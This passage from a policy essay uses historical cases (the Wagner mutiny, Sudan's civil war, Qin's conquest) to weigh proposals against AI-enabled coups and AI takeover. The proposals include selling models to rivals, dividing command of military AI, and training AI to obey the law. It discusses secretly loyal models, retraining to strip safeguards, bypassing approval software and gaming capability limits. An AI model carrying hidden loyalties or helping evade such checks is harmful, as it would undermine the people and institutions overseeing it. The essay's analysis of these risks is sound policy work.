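On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused because the order would have put Wagner under generals he had been publicly insulting for months. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column of several thousand drove towards Moscow. They shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the capital.

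Few ground troops tried to stop Wagner's fighters, but no important unit joined them either. Plotters need their opponents to stay silent, but General Sergei Surovikin, who had been close to Prigozhin, recorded an appeal to the fighters to turn back, and Putin called the mutiny treason on television. By that evening Prigozhin had accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus, under which he would move there and Russia would drop the charges against him.

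The state then absorbed Wagner after all. Its fighters could sign contracts with the defence ministry, go home or leave for Belarus. Wagner handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment, and the ministry took over much of the group's work in Africa. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, two months after the mutiny.

The order to absorb Wagner set off the mutiny, so a government that moves against a rival may provoke the attack it fears. Wagner had weapons and experienced soldiers, but it was paid and supplied by the state it was threatening. Prigozhin had to win within days or make a deal that nobody could force Putin to honour. The other Russian forces were a weak check because most of them waited to see what would happen. That was enough to stop this mutiny, which needed their support, but it might not have stopped one that could succeed without them.

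### Sudan's two armies

Sudan's ruler Omar al-Bashir set up the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, largely from militias that had fought for him in the western region of Darfur. He used them to fight rebels and to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces removed him together.

Sudan's two forces also combined against the civilians who were meant to replace Omar al-Bashir. In October 2021 the army's chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the head of the Rapid Support Forces, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, overthrew the transitional government they shared with civilian politicians. A new agreement in December 2022 promised a return to civilian rule and a merger of the two forces. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, while Dagalo wanted ten.

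War broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The Rapid Support Forces had perhaps 100,000 fighters and their own income from gold, so the army could not cut off their money as Russia could have cut off Wagner's. The army recovered the capital in March 2025. Seven months later the Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. By then the war had driven more than ten million people from their homes.

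The two forces checked each other in the narrow sense that neither Burhan nor Dagalo could rule the whole country. But Sudan's civilians gained nothing from having two armies. The forces cooperated to remove a civilian government, then fought when one was about to be absorbed into the other. Companies with capable AI might likewise stop any one of them from ruling alone without protecting anyone else's freedom.

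### How often states balanced against the strongest

Countries are like AI companies, and unlike presidential guards, in that no ruler created them to serve a purpose. The expectation that countries will balance against the strongest comes largely from modern Europe's history. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight co-authors tested it on eight international systems outside modern Europe. These spanned more than 2,000 years and included the ancient Near East, the Mediterranean in Rome's time, and China before its unification. They found no general tendency towards balance. States often tried to resist, but one of them came to dominate often enough that Europe's record looks unusual.

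Weaker states waited for one another to fight, were unsure which neighbour was the main threat, or could not copy the leader's reforms because powerful people at home would lose from them. The difficulty of governing conquered territory often held back a would-be conqueror more than any alliance did. Distant provinces needed loyal governors, garrisons and tax collectors. AI that could do this work would weaken a limit that protected many states whose neighbours never came to their aid.

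Victoria Tin-bor Hui studied the rival states of ancient China in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). In the fourth century BC seven large states competed for power, and Qin, in the west, was not the strongest. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang reorganised it for war, introducing mass conscription and giving land and rank to soldiers who killed enemies. The other states sometimes united against Qin. In 296 BC three of them broke through its defences and made it give back territory.

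These alliances didn't last, because their members also wanted one another's land. In 284 BC Qin joined four other states to crush Qi, the state most able to match Qin. Qin then offered its neighbours separate deals, bribed their ministers and fought them one or two at a time. It conquered the last six states between 230 and 221 BC. Qi stayed out of the war while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without fighting.

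The contest lasted more than a century, so Qin's rivals had time to see the danger. They failed to stop Qin because, at nearly every stage, each could gain something by making a deal with it or attacking another state. Trailing AI companies would face similar temptations and have much less time, though working courts could hold them to an agreement.

### What carries over to AI

Rulers build counterweights to protect themselves, so the research on coups mostly concerns stopping someone who wants to replace the ruler. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups. It leaves out *self-coups*, another name for executive coups, and focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. A president would probably command the army, the police and any presidential guard, and a guard with excellent AI would give the president one more force to use against everyone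 else.

Self-coups have more often depended on whether soldiers would obey than on whether a rival force opposed them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. No rival army was there to stop them, but many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours 190 members had entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. An armed force of obedient machines might have cleared the building before the vote.

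Past rulers also ran short of people they could trust. In Syria, Asad's Alawite sect made up 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been only 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order by force can take as many as 20 per 1,000 people, as it did in Northern Ireland. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, or roughly 0.14 men of that age per 1,000 people. To match a force of 20 per 1,000, each of them would have needed to direct about 140 machines, each doing one man's work. A ruler with such machines would not need to recruit outsiders, who were the most likely to defect.

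Separate AI suppliers could still make a coup harder. Tom Davidson told Filan that a company planning a coup would probably want to get its AI into the armed forces faster than its competitors. If another company's AI controlled half the military, success would be much less certain. He also expects a future military to run on hundreds of different AI systems, which might be very hard for one company to control. De Bruin's evidence on coup success supports this, but the rival forces she studied resisted because they had something to lose. An AI system has no career or regiment to protect, so resistance would have to come from its training or from the people in charge of it.

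Some of these confrontations also stayed short because soldiers were reluctant to fight, as when most Russian soldiers avoided fighting Wagner. If machines replaced the soldiers, a plotter with a tenth of the army might find it harder to win by bluffing, but two rival forces might also keep fighting long after people would have stopped. The risk that a failed coup becomes a civil war could therefore be higher than in De Bruin's figures, which come from human armies.

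None of these forces could copy itself, and none grew as fast as AI might. Iraq's Republican Guard expanded from about one brigade in 1980 to seven by 1986, or roughly 38 per cent a year. When Saddam later expanded it to 28 brigades, he had to recruit well beyond his own circle. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase sevenfold in about ten months without any new recruits, though the company's military strength would probably grow more slowly.

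## Arrangements to keep several holders capable, and their costs

Hafez al-Asad could keep his armed forces roughly equal in strength by deciding how many men and tanks each one got. Nobody allots chips and researchers to the leading AI companies, and Cotra thinks it would be difficult to deliberately keep several of them equally capable. Most proposals accept that one company will lead, and try to limit how far ahead it gets or what its head can do with the lead.

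### Selling whatever a company uses itself

Cotra would require every AI company to sell any model that it uses internally. A government or a competitor could then defend itself with AI as good as the leading company's. A company chief who wanted to keep the best model private would have to break the law or leave the model unused.

The leading companies would have a commercial reason to resist such arrangements. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may do better to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't.

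A third party would have to check compliance, as Cotra acknowledges. To detect tampering, Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights just after training, which will no longer match if anyone alters them. Inspectors could use the same technique to check that customers are getting the same weights the company uses internally, by comparing the fingerprints of the two models. They would also need records of what all the company's chips were doing, in case it was running another model it hadn't declared.

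Customers can get a worse service than a company's own staff even when both use the same weights. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could degrade answers, without notice, for users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A company could also set a price few can pay, or reserve most of its chips for its own staff.

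A company chief could get around the rule by calling the best model an unfinished experiment. Companies run many test versions, so the rule would need an exemption for testing, and a plotter could do a lot of planning under it. A president could forbid the sale on security grounds while federal agencies went on using the model. The government forbade the sale of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on those grounds for a time.

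### Sharing dangerous abilities with people who can object

Some AI abilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone, so Forethought proposes giving different groups access to different ones. The public would get AI that is good at strategy and general office work wherever possible. The strongest hacking abilities would go first to people who secure AI companies, the armed forces and other critical systems, and later to others. Employees and auditors would share access to the AI that does AI research. Only a small group could use AI to design weapons, and both the executive and the legislature would supervise that group.

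When the public can't use an AI ability, Forethought wants other trusted people to get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. These people would include the company's board, auditors, legislators from several parties and perhaps officials of friendly governments. Courts would have a smaller part, mainly supervising any single national project and possibly vetoing unlawful military orders.

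The reasoning is that the risk of theft and misuse grows with the number of people who have access, while the risk of a coup is highest when only one person does. Giving several dozen people access instead of one could therefore remove much of the coup risk and add fairly little risk of misuse. Giving nobody access would be safe only if nobody could get around the safeguards, because the first person to do so would be the only one with access.

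Both the companies and the executive branch would have to obey the rules. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors enough access to confirm that the companies' disclosures are accurate and their redactions justified. It also proposes protecting whistleblowers, logging who uses the most dangerous AI abilities, and setting up AI systems to alert outsiders if someone asks them for help with a coup.

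An excellent AI adviser gives a senator early warning, but no command over soldiers. A president could reduce that benefit by classifying the information or withdrawing security clearances. But suddenly cutting off the opposition party's access would itself be a warning, so a plotter would prefer to avoid it.

### Selling rivals an older model

In an appendix to Forethought's note on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson suggest a rule that would help competitors more directly. They would require the leader to sell other AI developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A competitor could run such a model on its own chips and adapt it, and the leader couldn't switch it off. They would also require the leader to offer cheap online access to models close to its best. They think measures like these, if implemented well, could make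 a decisive advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

The rule permits a gap in effective compute, so the permitted lag in months depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a lag of *L* years is a gap of *G*<sup>*L*</sup>, and a tenfold gap is a lag of 1/log<sub>10</sub> *G* years. That is one year when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and four months when it grows a thousandfold. The permitted lag shortens automatically as progress speeds up, which is useful because Congress might be slow to change the rule.

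At tenfold growth a year, the rule would hardly matter, because anyone could already download a better model than the leader would have to sell. The newsletter Hyperdensity cites a finding by Britain's official AI safety institute that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which at that rate is a gap of 2.2 to 3.8 times. At thousandfold growth, a seven-month lag would be a gap of 56 times, and the rule would give competitors a much better model than they could download.

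But a tenfold gap is too large for a few rivals to close by combining. If power is proportional to effective compute, two rivals that rely on the models they bought together have a fifth of the leader's power, and three have three-tenths. Even if power grew only with the square root of effective compute, the leader would have 3.2 times as much as each rival, slightly more than three of them combined. Under the proportional assumption, two equal rivals can match the leader only if the gap is no more than twofold, and three only if it is no more than threefold. The table shows how soon the leader would have to sell a model under each limit.

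| Largest permitted gap | Tenfold growth a year | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 months | 1.9 months | 29 days |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 18 days |

If a stricter limit made a company hand over each model within a few weeks, the company would have less time to test it and less reason to pay for developing it, unless buyers paid a good part of the development cost. Each buyer would also give spies another place to steal from, although the model they stole would be an older one.

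Inspectors would have trouble measuring the gap because they can count chips and hours but have to estimate how efficient a company's training methods are. If a leader understated its best model's effective compute by a factor of three, it could keep a thirtyfold gap while appearing to obey.

A model that competitors bought from the leader might have a secret loyalty. With the weights, they could examine it more thoroughly than if they could only access it online. But Forethought wants auditors to see the training data too, and ideally the code, so a good version of the rule would include both in the sale.

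Delay would be the easiest way to defeat the rule. If effective compute were growing a thousandfold a year, a leader that delayed a sale in court for six months would widen a tenfold gap to about 320-fold. A president could also ban the sales to protect secrets. But a competitor would still have the weights it had already bought, whereas a customer with only online access would lose the use of the model when that access ended.

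Competitors could instead get help building their own models. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* favours more competition among the companies that supply computing power, fairer conditions for developing models and open channels for distributing them. Konwinski wants a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, where academics could work with frontier-scale computing power. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest private companies. It might be better at finding flaws in the leader's models than at rivalling them, and it would be less independent if most of its money came from the government it might have to resist.

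### Dividing command of military AI

Forethought wants armies to buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's products couldn't give a plotter control of the whole army. But buying from three manufacturers gives little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design and pilot their drones. The AI therefore has to come from several developers too, and inspectors would have to trace which models helped write the software in each weapon.

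Defence ministries would have to obey this rule, and they already have an ordinary reason to want several suppliers. The rule works better against the head of a company than against a president, who can keep three suppliers and still choose the three least likely to refuse. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic shows how easily a government can drop a supplier that refuses.

Forethought also proposes that no one be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. The army could keep its usual chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines. A general would then need the cooperation of many officers, as generals do now. Alternatively, machines could fight in large groups but act only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto.

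The number of approvals matters less than who chooses the approvers. Suppose five people must all agree, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of approving an illegal order. The order has about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through. If a president replaces them with loyalists who each have an 80 per cent chance of approving it, the chance rises to 33 per cent.

Requiring approval from everyone also slows a real defence. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable in time, all five will approve a proper order only 77 per cent of the time. Requiring any three of the five raises that to 99.9 per cent, but then enough of the original five would approve an illegal order 16 per cent of the time. An army might reasonably require three approvals for use against foreign missiles and all five for anything inside the country.

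More speculatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, which would preserve the old check they provide where it matters most. Compliance would also be fairly easy to test before deployment, though a plotter might try to make the weapons identify protesters as foreign invaders.

Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. That would help against an army secretly loyal to a plotter, but a plotter who got hold of the switch could disable a law-abiding army. So several people in different institutions would each need to be able to shut down part of the force, with nobody able to shut down all of it.

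A president would probably challenge these rules in court before breaking them. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, so a law letting other officials block presidential orders would raise a serious constitutional question. Auditors could check the software that counts approvals, but during an emergency a president could order engineers to bypass it. The protection would then depend on whether the engineers refused, or whether AI had replaced them too.

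### Training AI to obey the law

Soldiers who refuse illegal orders protect a country because they put their duty to the law before their duty to a commander. Cotra and Forethought want developers to train AI systems to likewise obey the law over any leader. Cotra would also add internal controls to make it difficult for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise.

It is hard to decide what the law requires when people disagree about it, as they would if two candidates each claimed to have won the presidency. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers enormous power, since they might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If AI always followed a committee or a supreme court, the members of that body could stage a coup themselves. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that suddenly claimed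 to be the government, but obedient machines might not. An AI that relied on its own reading of the text might act on a loophole that no reasonable person would accept.

Forethought doesn't settle on any of these. It recommends a huge effort to find strange and controversial cases before deployment, then choosing the principles that fail catastrophically in the fewest of them. It also suggests a variation in which the AI predicts what a committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though this is harder to define.

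Even perfect obedience to the law would leave gaps. Inserting a secret loyalty into a model may be legal, so developers would have to forbid it separately. An elected leader who controls the legislature could also change the law first, as leaders have done in many slow seizures of power.

Developers and anyone else able to modify their models would have to obey this rule. Independent testers could try to talk a model into helping with a coup, and auditors could look for hidden objectives in its weights and training data. The simplest way to remove the rule is to retrain a copy of the model. Researchers often retrain models for good reasons, so a company can't just ban retraining. Forethought suggests putting different teams in charge of different stages of training, and requiring more people to approve projects that use more computing power.

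### Capability ceilings

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

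In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits are meant to keep people in control of AI, and a separate passage credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Kaplan, replying to the idea of limits based on perplexity, was concerned about AI improving itself without human oversight. Neither proposed ceilings as a way to keep companies close together, so any effect on companies' leads would be a side effect.

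A limit on perplexity alone would leave companies free to improve their models in later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

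A ceiling could make a lead less dangerous without making it shorter. If a leader reaches the ceiling four months before its competitor and then improves at half its old pace, by the time the competitor arrives the leader will have made only as much further progress as it used to make in two months. The capability gap will have halved, although the competitor will still be four months behind. Across Ivanov's range, the remaining gap would be worth between 1.4 and 3 months of progress at the old pace.

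The benefit might disappear when the ceiling rose. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning that companies would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and has its own safety problems. They could also use the pause to find better training methods, and the company with the most researchers and chips might come out of it with the most unused ideas.

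Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a temporary cap on perplexity would be good but other ways of slowing progress would be better. They point out that a company could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". It would presumably score badly on ordinary text, because it would never expect a word like "zebra". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies.

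Publishing the scores may help rivals more than the ceiling does, because weaker holders need to know who is ahead before they can combine against that holder. Pachocki admitted, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Ceilings would also create a powerful new office, because whoever judges the safeguards decides which company may pass the limit first. A president who controlled that office could approve an ally in a week and keep everyone else waiting for months. A ceiling helps preserve a balance only if the office is independent and the ceiling also applies to the government's own projects.

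### The case for having fewer holders

Competition may be a greater danger than one-person rule. Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe, so keeping several companies level could make an AI takeover more likely. Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, and they agree that racing could stop companies from pausing then. They add that racing could also make coups more likely, since protections against coups take time to develop.

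A commenter on Forethought's paper about coups goes further, arguing that a human takeover might be the best available outcome if it is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one by ending the race that causes most of the risk. Few people would welcome that conclusion, but the choice does depend on how much worse an AI takeover would be and whether a human takeover would prevent it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that merging all the projects would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10 to 5 per cent and raise the risk of permanent one-person rule from 5 to 25 per cent. The merger would add four times as much risk as it removed, so it would reduce expected harm only if one-person rule were less than a quarter as bad as an AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, but recognise that many people put it higher and might reasonably prefer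 to merge.

They also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk much. Pooling all the American chips could lengthen the lead over China and give the United States more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The government would also find it politically difficult to stop a project it had set up to beat China, however far ahead that project was. Several companies can compete to look responsible as well as to move fast, and regulation could restrain the worst of the racing.

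Security is another reason to prefer one project, which would have fewer systems to defend, more money and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

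The most obvious drawback of wide access is that a rule meant to equip the people who would stop a coup would also equip some plotters. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* calls Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos sensible because it gave defenders time. As similar abilities reach competitors and open models, a smaller group with less expertise can attack important digital infrastructure.

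Restrictions may not delay outsiders for long, however. Palladium describes the release of a Chinese open-weight model about as powerful as an American model that the US government had restricted because it might serve as a cyber weapon. This is a better argument for Forethought's approach of giving hacking abilities to defenders first than for keeping them in one place permanently, since outsiders will get something similar anyway.

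### One project with internal checks

A single project could be much less dangerous than a simple monopoly. In one version that Hadshar and Davidson describe, the project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. There would be no domestic race to train the largest model, and customers could still choose between suppliers.

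Forethought would add supervision by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries. Senior officials would be able to check one another, and formal rules would ban using the AI for a person's or a party's political gain. Forethought also prefers a partnership with private companies to outright nationalisation.

The main objection is that all these checks are policies that the people in charge could withdraw. If the project stopped sharing its models, the private companies would still have customers but no practice in training a frontier model.

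Supporters of a single project can fairly answer that a weight-sale rule is also a policy. Companies' promises are policies too, and a president or a company chief could remove either kind of protection. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future with widely distributed power as safer, but the company's *Our principles* says it expects to update its positions and can imagine having to trade off some empowerment.

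If a government repeals a weight-sale rule, the leader's competitors still have their own chips, researchers and models, and they can object while the gap is growing. But if the head of a single project cancels its internal checks, nobody outside has comparable AI. Forethought argues that protections are harder to remove when they impose little burden, are well established and are easy to justify, which is a reason to introduce them early under either system.

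Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each system matters more than the number of projects. Three companies that depended on the same president and kept their best models secret could be a weaker check than one project that Congress, the courts and foreign allies could inspect.
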